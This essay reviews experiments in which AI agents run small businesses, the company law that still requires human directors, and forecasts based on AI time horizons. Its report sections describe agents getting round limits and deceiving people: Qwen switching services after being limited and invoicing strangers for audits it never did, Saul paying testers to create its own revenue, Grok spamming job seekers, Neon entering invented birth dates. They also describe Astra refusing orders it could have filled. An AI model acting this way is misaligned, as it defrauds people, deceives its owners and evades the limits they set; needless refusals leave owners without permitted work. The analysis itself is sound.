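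Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the app GutCheck went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing. The agent, called Saul, made some useful changes to the code, then sensibly decided that the app needed customers more than features. It couldn't reach them because its browser tools couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors stopped it from buying adverts from Apple and Meta.

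So Saul bought users by ordering 50 testers for $99.50, and it set up the order to encourage them to pay for the app, which meant spending GutCheck's money to create its own revenue. Neither of Saul's payment cards worked, and it spent three hours persuading the testing company by email to take a bank transfer. By the time the company was ready to send the app to the testers, the 24 hours were over. Saul had also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, starting with a discount plan at $4.99 a year and finishing with a free app. Even if all 66 users had bought the $4.99 plan, it would have earned only $329.

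Bottleneck's headline gives the loss as $447, but the company's cash fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. The testers cost exactly $99.50, and the rest of the reported loss may be the cost of running the model.

Some of this behaviour may have come from the instructions. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) reports that Bottleneck told Saul it would close the company for good unless revenue and users grew significantly within 24 hours, and that any money left over would count for nothing. Commenters compared this with departments that waste their budgets each year to avoid losing them. Others replied that pressure doesn't excuse deception, and that Saul could have said the job was impossible. Both points are reasonable. Many owners set bad targets, so an owner would want an agent that stays honest when given one.

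Bottleneck Labs' second test, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), published in September, gave seven models $300 each, 72 hours and better browsing tools than in the first test. The prompt, which told them to make as much money as they could, was milder than before, but the models behaved worse. They sent 2,797 emails, and their only revenue was $5 that Grok paid itself.

Grok collected about 780 addresses of people looking for work on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and sent them offers to improve their CVs. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. Qwen started by sending people free reports on their software. When its email provider limited its messages, it bought another email service, and when that blocked it too, it used the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices to their recipients. Through Stripe it sent strangers 50 invoices, for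 between $49 and $599 each, for detailed audits that it had not done and that nobody had ordered. Its reasoning included the question of whether this was too aggressive and the conclusion that it was "a legitimate sales action".

Qwen sent invoices totalling $12,350, and Grok sent another $81 in invoices. Bottleneck stopped both agents and cancelled every invoice. If Bottleneck had acted more slowly, someone might have paid an invoice by mistake, and the payment would have counted as revenue in the test.

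Almost all the other agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. Saul had been much busier in July because its scaffold kept sending it a message to continue. It took in 320.7 million tokens in one day, more than the 274 million that all seven later agents used together in three days. The constant prompting also had a drawback, because Saul might not have changed the price six times if it had had less to do.

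### Ability, access and trust

Saul failed partly because of problems with access. A person could have logged in to Meta, posted on Reddit and typed in a card number in less time than Saul spent on any one of them. Saul also lost three of its 24 hours to a computer crash, after it failed to notice that Chrome had used up all the memory. That was a failure of ability, but a small one that a better scaffold could prevent.

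Limited access explains less of the second test's results. Bottleneck had supplied browsing tools meant to get past bot checks, and each agent could take card payments. But the seven agents' paid adverts appeared only 76 times in total, and only 11 real people visited their websites. Even at a conversion rate of 4 per cent, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that none of the 11 bought anything. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone wanted the products. It does show that the agents preferred bulk email, which cost them almost nothing, to adverts, even though they had money for adverts.

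Make Me a Million-Bench gives a cleaner comparison, because its three models had the same tools, rules and money. Fable's businesses spent only about a fifth more than Neon's, yet Fable made 11 sales and Neon made one. Access can't explain that difference, so Fable probably chose better products or wrote better adverts, though five businesses are a small sample.

Astra's lack of sales is harder to interpret because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. If it paid $2.50 a click, that bought 26 visitors for each site, or 130 in all. At Fable's conversion rate, 130 visitors would produce no sales about 11 per cent of the time, so Astra was either unlucky or somewhat worse at selling. If its clicks cost less, it had more visitors, and bad luck is a less likely explanation.

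But Astra also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it refused some orders it could have filled, including one involving a Santa actor who was available in time. These refusals came from poor judgement, which extra tools would not have fixed.

Some barriers existed only because a model respected them. Astra wouldn't accept a website's terms of service on behalf of a business, and it asked for human help 21 times in a test meant to involve none. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a form, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon twice entered invented dates and continued. It was the most independent of the three, but it also promised customers things it didn't yet have.

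Identity checks that stop an honest AI agent are easy for a dishonest one to pass, so a test that rewards agents for working without human help will tend to favour dishonest models, which should worry business owners. Giving honest agents a legitimate way to pass these checks would remove much of the conflict between honesty and independence, but that depends on how banks and websites identify their customers.

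Trust is the least certain of the three explanations. Fable's sites were a few days old, and a family ordering programmes for a funeral the next morning has good reason to avoid a printer it has never heard of. That could explain much of the gap between 1.7 and 4 per cent, especially if the 4 per cent includes established businesses with reviews and returning customers. A human founder's new site would have the same problem, but human founders often make their first sales to former colleagues, friends and people those friends refer.

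An agent has no former colleagues to contact, so cold outreach is its closest substitute for a network. Bottleneck's results show why Andon Labs banned cold outreach, but the ban also excludes the careful approaches that many human founders depend on. Saul's best moment in July was a polite email to the right person, which achieved more than most of the 2,797 emails did. Saul asked Jeffrey Roberts, who runs a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, whether it could mention GutCheck on the group's forum. Roberts agreed, and when a check for bots blocked Saul's post, he agreed to post it himself.

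Qwen had a smaller success of the same kind when a programmer recommended CodeProbe on X in return for a free audit. Neither favour led to revenue, but both suggest that people will help an AI-run business if it offers them something relevant. A better rule might let each agent approach 20 people in three days, which would make it choose them carefully.

### What three days can show

Human founders often need months to find a product that people will buy, and many never do. Critics quoted by 褚 pointed out that even a good human founder could seldom raise an app's revenue within 24 hours, and that a single run without a comparison can show only that one agent failed with one niche app. One critic called the July test an advertisement. The criticism is fair about revenue, but three days were enough to show that Qwen would invoice strangers, and an owner doesn't need a longer trial to decide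 that invoices should require approval.

More time would not necessarily have made the businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench profitable. A new business often loses money at first because it pays set-up costs before it earns anything, and a longer run spreads those costs over more sales. More time would have made Rescheck Desk profitable only if it had spent more than $134 of its $450 on set-up. Exhibit Volume's total loss of $18 suggests that set-up cost far less. If so, Rescheck Desk was losing money on each new customer, and another month would have increased the loss.

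Fable needed to improve, and with a month it could have dropped Santa Picked Up, moved the money to Rescheck Desk and tested different adverts and prices. It's unclear whether it would have done so, since most models in E-Commerce Bench failed to bargain down a supplier's price over a whole simulated year. A longer test could measure the cost of winning a customer in the first and fourth weeks. That cost should fall if the model is learning, even if the business hasn't yet made a profit.

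The season matters too, because Andon Labs launched the businesses less than four weeks before Christmas, and names such as Santa Picked Up and Jolly Take suggest that some depended on Christmas demand. Those businesses' sales would probably have collapsed in January, while builders would still have needed permits.

Short tests can also make bad businesses look better than they are, because refunds, complaints and disputed card payments arrive later than sales. Grok's CV service attracted a public complaint within days, and anyone who later searched for the service's name might have found the complaint. This has no effect on the result of a three-day test, but a founder who wanted to stay in business for a year would have to deal with it.

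Some companies already sell services that use AI to start businesses, which should eventually produce longer track records. Polsia, founded by Ben Cera, lets anyone launch an AI-run business for $50 a month plus 20 per cent of the business's revenue. The figure in Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* is the company's own claim, from an interview with Cera, and refers to Polsia's income rather than its customers'.

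How much Polsia's customers sold depends on where the $689,000 came from. If it all came from subscriptions, it would amount to 13,780 monthly payments from customers whose businesses might have sold nothing. If it all came from the 20 per cent share, those businesses would have sold about $3.4 million. A customer's business has to take in $62.50 a month to cover Polsia's charges, before paying for any adverts. The share of customers whose businesses stay above that level for a year would be a better measure of AI founders than any total.

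## What still needs a person

Even an AI system that managed a company well would need a person to open the company's bank account and, in many places, to sit on its board. Most of these requirements involve much less than making the company's decisions, so they would not keep AI in an assistant's role.

### Directors, officers and signatures

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, doesn't allow AI directors. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every member of a corporation's board to be a natural person, which means a human being, not a company. But others can manage the business under the board's direction. A board can consist of one person, who can approve a decision by electronic message without holding a meeting. The rules on boards don't limit how many boards that person can join.

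The law is less clear on whether officers, such as the chief executive, must be human. A Delaware corporation needs officers who can sign its documents, but the section on officers doesn't require them to be human. Bishop, in *Is There A President AI In Your Corporation's Future?*, finds a similar gap in California's law. Courts might still decide that software can't hold an office, since Delaware's section assumes that a "person" holds it. A company could avoid the question by letting an AI system make the decisions and having a human officer sign the documents.

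In the United Kingdom, the *Companies Act 2006* requires a company to have at least one human director aged 16 or over. The other directors can be companies for now, because a rule requiring every director to be human is not yet fully in force. Since 18 November 2025, directors and the people who own or control a company have also had to prove their identity to Companies House, the official registrar. Acting as a director without this check is an offence, although the director's decisions remain valid. The check applies to the individual, so one verified person could direct many companies.

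British company directors have a legal duty to exercise reasonable care and independent judgement, so a director who signs whatever an AI system proposes may be breaking the law. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on experts chosen with reasonable care. An AI system's forecast might count as a company record, but the law describes the expert as a "person", so a director who relied on the system as an expert might not be protected.

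Owners can't easily blame the AI system either. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). If someone had paid one of the invoices that Qwen sent to strangers and then sued in California, that defence would have failed. The victim would still have had to prove the rest of the case.

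### New laws for and against AI managers

A draft Delaware bill would allow an AI agent to manage a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that an AIC could sign contracts, own property and be sued, but only within a supervised trial programme. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes the proposal as potentially one of the first formal legal frameworks for business conducted by AI agents.

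The Delaware bill had cleared a legislative subcommittee by early December, according to Markovic, but it has attracted opposition and doubts. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor in October to request documents about it. In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) identifies transparency as a big open question.

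PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that Argentina's President Javier Milei submitted a bill in May for "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots would operate. Human shareholders would be optional, but each company would have to disclose its ultimate beneficial owners, the people who ultimately benefit from it. A company with no human shareholders might have nobody to disclose, and the safeguard would then fail where it is most needed.

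By June 2026, at least nine American state legislatures had considered or passed laws declaring that AI can't have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted theirs. A bill in the Ohio Legislature would also ban AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers.

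Denying AI systems legal personhood does little to stop them from managing companies, because a company is already a legal person and its human director can follow an AI system's decisions. A director can do this as easily in Idaho, which denies AI personhood, as in Delaware. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers would go further, but a court would have to distinguish an AI manager from an AI adviser whose advice the company always takes.

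Some lawyers would rather relax the rule on directors. Daeenabi argues in a law-review note that corporations should be free to choose AI directors alongside human ones. A mixed board would still include people who could be sued, though they might be held liable for decisions they had voted against.

### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that software can already control an American company that has no human members. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of company that doesn't need a board. Its owners, called members, set its rules in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

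1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do what a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The LLC owns the property and signs the contracts, since the software never becomes a legal person. The operating agreement turns the software's output into the LLC's decisions, which works only if someone can prove in court what that output was. The software also has to detect when the LLC needs a lawyer and hire one, because the LLC will lose any lawsuit it fails to answer.

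The fourth step is the controversial one. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But this is only a default, which the operating agreement can change or remove (Bayern 2019, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*). New York allows 180 days, or whatever period the agreement sets.

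Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, thinks courts would refuse to let such a company continue, because lawmakers never intended the result. Bayern replies that it is hard to see who would bring the case. If a woman sells her house to an LLC and later learns that software controls it, she has been paid and has lost nothing. This reply is convincing for private buyers and sellers but weaker for governments, since Bayern accepts that a state could seek to dissolve the LLC.

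Bayern also offers two ways to avoid the fourth step. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then leave both. Or an LLC could have thousands of members who can change its rules only by unanimous vote, so in practice they never do. It would probably be enough for one state to accept any of these methods, because American states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

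LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern has shown how to give an algorithm legal personhood, but is horrified by it and warns that it may threaten human survival. This objection is a reason to change the law, but it doesn't dispute Bayern's reading of it.

Most businesses, though, don't need a company without members. An LLC with no members has nobody to receive its profits, so an ordinary investor has little reason to create one. The investor can remain the only member, adopt the same operating agreement and collect the profits while software runs the business. Bayern similarly says that one cooperating human is enough. The law therefore allows a good deal of AI management even if Scherer is right about the fourth step.

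### Accounts and identity checks

A company also needs a bank account, a way to take payments and somewhere to find customers. To prevent money laundering, banks generally have to identify the people who own or control a business. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that software could avoid banks by using Bitcoin. That may suit a business that sells computing power to other programs, but a family ordering funeral programmes will expect to pay by card.

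*781 Cycles. $0 Revenue*, an anonymous project, ran 14 AI agents through 781 rounds of decisions. They built more than 13 products but attracted no users. Social networks asked for phone numbers and an account history, app stores wanted a verified developer, and registering a web domain required a person's identity and payment. The project concludes that every useful route to customers now requires proof of a human identity, and that these checks tightened between 2024 and 2026.

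That conclusion is too broad, because the project was designed to test an anonymous company. A person who refused to give a name or phone number would have failed many of the same checks. The project also lists Google's tool for managing how a site appears in search results as a barrier, because the tool requires proof of ownership. An owner who had registered the domain could have given the agent the access it needed to provide that proof.

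Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a business that handled the checks by having its human owner open the accounts and supply a prepaid card with $100. The owner then stepped back, and an AI agent called Tally chose a product, a $39 guide to running agents. Tally began selling it through Stripe and posting on Bluesky and X under a label that identifies it as an AI. By the end of the second day it had 24 visitors and no sales. Two days is too short to judge the product, but the result shows that access isn't the only obstacle.

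The table compares the main barriers with what happened in these projects and in the tests by Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs.

| Barrier | What a person supplies | What agents could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account and card | Proof of identity, and money | Spend within a limit in Andon Labs' test; Saul's cards failed |
| Taking payments | A verified business | Sell through Stripe |
| Advertising | An account and a way to pay | Buy Google adverts in Andon Labs' test; Saul couldn't log in to Apple or Meta |
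| Social media | A phone number and often an account history | Post on Bluesky and X; checks blocked Saul on Reddit |
| App stores | A verified developer account | Untested, because *781 Cycles* never got past the check |

Payment and advertising services are starting to accept agents that have an identified owner, while anonymous agents face more checks than before. Andon Labs' Pion platform bundles much of this access. Most of the checks happen once, when somebody opens the account, so they hinder founding a firm more than running one, and they do not require the owner to supervise what the agent does afterwards.

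Spending limits restrain an agent for longer than instructions to stop. The owner of Tally, an AI agent, can tell it to stop with a file named STOP, but by Tally's own account, the file works only if Tally obeys it. Its prepaid card would prevent it from spending more than $100 even if it ignored the file.

### Shah's adviser and Ngo's board

If the law requires only a name and a signature, owners can choose how much to decide for themselves. Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo debated how much people would still decide in a 2019 discussion of Drexler's AI services. Ngo expected companies to remove people from decisions because people are slow. Shah agreed about decisions that need a quick response, such as in surgery or war, but not about strategy. He expected people to remain chief executives for a long time, with AI advisers doing most of the work.

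Shah compared a person checking an AI's proposals to a driver using Google Maps, who almost always accepts the route but checks that it doesn't lead onto a closed road. Shah thought a company whose AI chief executive had nobody above it would have only a small advantage over one where a person checked the AI's proposals, because checking a proposal takes much less time than producing it. Other AI services could help with the checking.

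Ngo replied that a person in this position isn't really in charge, because the AI system would act on its own while the human stood ready to stop it. He compared the AI to today's chief executive and the human to today's board of directors. He also argued that a chief executive's work is almost all thinking, so advising on it is about as hard as doing it.

Ngo better describes who does the job. If the AI system finds the options, compares them and recommends one, and the human nearly always agrees, the human is chief executive only in title. Ngo's description also fits well with Delaware law, which already lets a human board direct a company that others manage.

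But Shah could accept the comparison with a board and still be right that the human matters. He answered that people have significant control over today's chief executives. Boards replace them, refuse acquisitions and set their pay, and chief executives may never propose what they expect the board to refuse. A person with the same power over an AI system would still control the company in an important sense.

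That power is useful only if the board knows enough to use it well. A driver can see that a road is closed, but a director may not be able to tell that a plausible plan to enter the Brazilian market rests on invented figures, like those accepted as customer data at Cirrus Sleep. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2016) warned that useful systems could make people complacent and leave software in charge in practice. Checking with a second AI system would help only if it made different mistakes from the first.

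### One owner with 100,000 firms

Steven Byrnes doubts that legal requirements or owners' preferences will keep people in charge. He argues that if every country banned AI from founding and running companies, businesses could hire a human frontman to sign the paperwork while AI made all the decisions, or operate without forming a legal company.

Byrnes also imagines an owner who likes being in charge and uses AI only for advice. Many people might do the same and build good businesses, but it takes only one person to decide to create 100,000 businesses at once instead of one great one. Byrnes calls that person's conglomerate "Everything, Inc." Its AI systems would look for opportunities, start businesses and spend the profits on chips to run more AI systems. He admits this is a caricature and doesn't expect a stable future of AI-run companies, but he thinks the incentive is real.

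The arithmetic supports his view of supervision. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year and owns 100,000 firms has 72 seconds a year for each, which is too little time to read a firm's accounts, let alone run it.

If lawmakers want human judgement in every major decision, a frontman who signs without reading defeats the law's purpose completely. If they want someone to punish, a frontman partly serves that purpose, because a director who breaks a legal duty can face personal consequences. But a frontman with no savings has little to lose and can't compensate many victims.

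*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) discusses software-controlled companies, which it calls machine corporations. According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it, but admit that they don't know how to stop people from being paid to pose as that person. A limit on board seats would help a little. If nobody could direct more than 20 companies, 100,000 firms would need 5,000 directors. At $10,000 a year per director, each firm would pay $500 a year, enough to rule out the tiniest businesses but trivial for a successful one.

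#### Liability

Operating without a legal company is riskier than Byrnes's argument suggests. PYMNTS's article on Argentina cites a 2023 case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which a federal court in California found that an online organisation run through blockchain software could count as a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so people who avoid company law to escape responsibility may increase their own liability.

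Splitting the conglomerate into separate companies has the opposite effect. Suppose an owner with $1 billion puts $10,000 into each of 100,000 companies. If one of them causes $500,000 of harm, its victims can usually collect no more than $10,000, but a single large company could have paid in full. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca, which warns that cheap AI entities make such splitting easy and capital requirements ineffective.

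Zucca also points out that the companies may all run on one model and fail together. If each of the 100,000 companies had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm in a year, about 1,000 would do so every year, and insurers could plan for that. If one defect made them all cause serious harm once in a century, the yearly average would be the same, but the bad year would bring 100 times as many claims. Insurers might refuse to cover such a group, or insist on human checks that the law doesn't require.

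Criminal law is another reason to want a person in control. Suppose breaking a rule would earn a company $1 million, with a 20 per cent chance of a $3 million fine. The expected fine is $600,000, so a system that only maximised profit would break the rule. A human manager facing a 20 per cent chance of prison would probably obey it. Hoel and Aguirre fear that machine corporations would have an advantage in any business where the expected gain from breaking the law exceeds the expected fine.

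#### Customers and bad decisions

Customer trust is a weaker barrier to automated management for small purchases. Someone buying a $10 app seldom asks who manages the company, and an owner could put a real person's name on the website. Trust matters more when a hospital signs a five-year software contract and wants somebody to call when the system fails. The hospital might insist on a human contact, though not necessarily on human management.

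Losses from bad decisions are currently a bigger obstacle to "Everything, Inc." than the law is. The 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost an average of $183 each in about three days, before model fees. At that rate, 100,000 of them would have lost $18.3 million. Byrnes's argument depends on AI-run firms making money on average. Once they do, running more of them would multiply the owner's profits.

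Even then, it will be worth having a person check some decisions. Suppose a two-hour review costs $200 and prevents a loss one time in 20. It is worth paying for only if the loss would exceed $4,000, so it would make sense for an owner to review a $10 million acquisition but not a $1,000 business. Byrnes's argument is therefore more persuasive for large numbers of small firms, and Shah's for large companies.

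The owner of many small firms could review the rules the firms share instead of each firm's decisions. A refund policy that wastes $50 per firm would waste $5 million across 100,000 firms, so it is worth reviewing carefully. Skyfall AI's Steve-001 already works partly this way, since the owner sets rules for what the agents can do without approval. Such an owner would still have considerable power, but would hardly be running each business with an AI assistant.

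### Which systems the barriers hold back

Specialised assistants avoid most of these barriers because they work inside companies that already have directors and bank accounts. A support agent for an online shop can issue refunds through the shop's existing payment system, and the shop remains responsible if a refund is wrong. A general agent that founds a new company needs somebody to supply all of this first. Companies may therefore adopt specialised assistants sooner even if a general agent would manage just as well.

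This advantage comes from the assistant's limited role rather than from specialised training. A general model that answered the same shop's customers would avoid the same barriers, but a specialised trading agent would face them if it tried to open its own brokerage account.

In a regulated profession, a specialised system may remain an assistant for longer than a general agent running an ordinary business, even if it makes fewer mistakes. A system that drafts court documents may need a lawyer to check and sign every one, while an agent running a gift shop may need the director's signature only a few times a year.

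Delaware's bill, if passed, would help general systems more than specialised ones. A general agent could then openly manage an AIC without a human board. A bookkeeping assistant would gain much less, because its work doesn't require a board's authority.

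## Forecasts of the order and the dates

Delaware's bill will matter most once AI can manage a company well, and some technology executives are betting on when that will happen. In February 2024, Sam Altman said that he and other chief executives had a betting pool on the year of the first one-person company worth a billion dollars (Fortune, 2024). Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* reports that the pool is now on the first billion-dollar company run entirely by AI agents, which Altman thought would probably take years.

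Altman also told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, although that is more an ambition than a forecast.

These events could happen many years apart. A company run by agents has no human manager, unlike a one-person company. An AI chief executive at OpenAI would manage thousands of employees. Some researchers also try to forecast when work will be fully automated, which is an even higher standard because AI would have to do everyone's job.

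### The one-person billion-dollar company

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was asked at the company's developer conference in May 2025 when the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear. He answered "2026", according to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Anthropic's CEO Says The First Billion Dollar Company Staffed By*. CEO Interviews reports that he said again in 2026 that such a company could appear that year. The forecast period ends on 31 December, and no company clearly fits the description yet.

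The nearest candidate is Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* (2026) gives the main figures from a *New York Times* report of 2 April. In 2025, its first full year, Medvi made $401 million in sales to 250,000 customers and kept 16.2 per cent of that as profit. It was on track for $1.8 billion in sales in 2026. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, had hired only his brother Elliot. According to Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam*, Altman told the newspaper that he appeared to have won his bet.

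Strictly, he hadn't, because Medvi has two people and the $1.8 billion is a projection of sales, not the company's value. Medvi may still be worth $1 billion. It made a profit of about $65 million in 2025 (0.162 × $401 million), so a buyer would have to pay more than 15 times that. If sales reached $1.8 billion at the same margin, profit would be about $292 million, and a price of three and a half times that would be enough. But Techdirt calls the business a scam and points to its regulatory trouble, and buyers pay much less for profits that a regulator might stop. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* also finds the story less promising on closer inspection.

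Medvi's headcount is misleading too. PYMNTS compares the company with Hims & Hers, a rival with 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in sales. But Medvi outsources the medical side to established telehealth suppliers, as Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait of AI-created GLP-1 e-prescriber* points out. If one clinician could look after 1,000 customers, Medvi's 250,000 customers would need 250 clinicians, all employed by other companies.

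Medvi is better evidence that AI can assist a founder than that it can manage a firm. AI tools wrote the website and answered customers' questions, and agents connected the company's systems. Gallagher designed the business and did the marketing. Even if Amodei's forecast comes true in the last weeks of the year, a human founder will have made the decisions.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

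Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

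Forecasts of revenue erred in the same direction. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on output or employment across the economy by now. That matters for forecasts about companies, because an AI system can become able to do a job long before any owner gives it the job.

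Todd scored company leaders as only slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Amodei made his prediction about 19 months before the end of 2026, so if that period is tripled, the first one-person billion-dollar company could appear as late as February 2030.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges the optimists much more harshly. By August it had settled five forecasts and counted four as wrong, including Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Part of the difference comes from the choice of forecasts. The Ledger picks the most prominent public predictions, and several of its misses were about AI replacing people at work. Todd mostly scores forecasts of numbers such as test results and revenue, where progress was faster than people expected.

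Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would write up to 90 per cent of code within six to nine months. The Ledger counts this as a miss, but Fortune (2026) reports that it turned out largely true at Anthropic itself. Both assessments can be right, because AI developers use their own newest models before most companies have worked out how to use the old ones. If an AI system ever manages a large department, it may well do so at an AI developer years before one does at an insurer.

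*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, was unusual in predicting very fast progress in detail. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. In July they raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, though they expect slower growth in computing power to delay it. An error of a year or two would be small for a forecast of this kind, but the dates for the scenario's hardest predictions have not yet arrived.

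### What a time horizon measures

Many forecasters extrapolate from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured in the hours they take a skilled person. The hours indicate difficulty, so a model with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for eight hours, and it usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

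METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 or 80 per cent. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate *p* as

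*T(p)* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Here *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has an *h* of 16 hours and, for simplicity, a *β* of 1, its 80 per cent horizon is 4 hours (16 × 0.25) and its 99 per cent horizon is about 10 minutes. The last figure is only an illustration, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure 99 per cent horizons and doesn't report them. But an owner would want a success rate much closer to 99 per cent than to 50 before letting a model pay the staff.

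The horizon has grown very quickly. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50 per cent horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, so by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

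The estimates have also become more uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Todd reports that models reached three hours at an 80 per cent success rate in April, when most forecasters had expected this at the end of the year. He had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which still seemed on track in October.

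### From an eight-hour day to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, 250 times the length of an eight-hour task. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore needs about eight doublings, a factor of 256, to reach a working year. That takes 32 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 56 months if it doubles every seven. METR (2026) estimated similar doubling times, about 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

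The starting date depends on how reliable the model has to be. Models passed a time horizon of eight hours at 50 per cent reliability around the beginning of 2026, which gives a year-long horizon between autumn 2028 and autumn 2030. If Todd's forecast holds, they should pass eight hours at 80 per cent reliability in early 2027, and the same calculation then gives a year-long horizon between autumn 2029 and autumn 2031.

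AI could shorten these times by speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study that found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If this faster progress cut the doubling time from four months to two, eight doublings would take 16 months. But the study covers only one company, and it measures progress on an index of abilities instead of the horizon itself.

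The calculation also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which past data contradict. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. The jump from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the length by ten. Nobody has data on how hard the doublings from eight hours to 2,000 will be.

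Extending this calculation shows how much it leaves out. Thirty years of running Nvidia comes to 60,000 working hours, about five doublings more than one year of work. On the same trend, a model that could manage a company for a year would be able to build Nvidia 20 to 35 months later.

### Why a long horizon may not be enough

METR gives three reasons why a model with an eight-hour horizon couldn't do every job. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee does far more in eight hours. The tasks are mostly in software and related fields. They are also well specified, so a program can check the answer, whereas many jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success.

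A year of running a firm may not be a 2,000-hour task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share them. Much of a company's work can be divided in the same way. A shop can answer 10,000 support questions with a model whose horizon is ten minutes. But deciding whether to enter a new market depends on what the company tried last year and what its customers thought of it, and an owner can't split that decision among 1,000 people. Most of a company's work therefore needs a model with only a short horizon, but a few decisions may need a very long one.

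Data on real office work already conflict with the extrapolation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the METR trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. He calculates that extending the trend gives the leading models an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work and 177 times Google's. That implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

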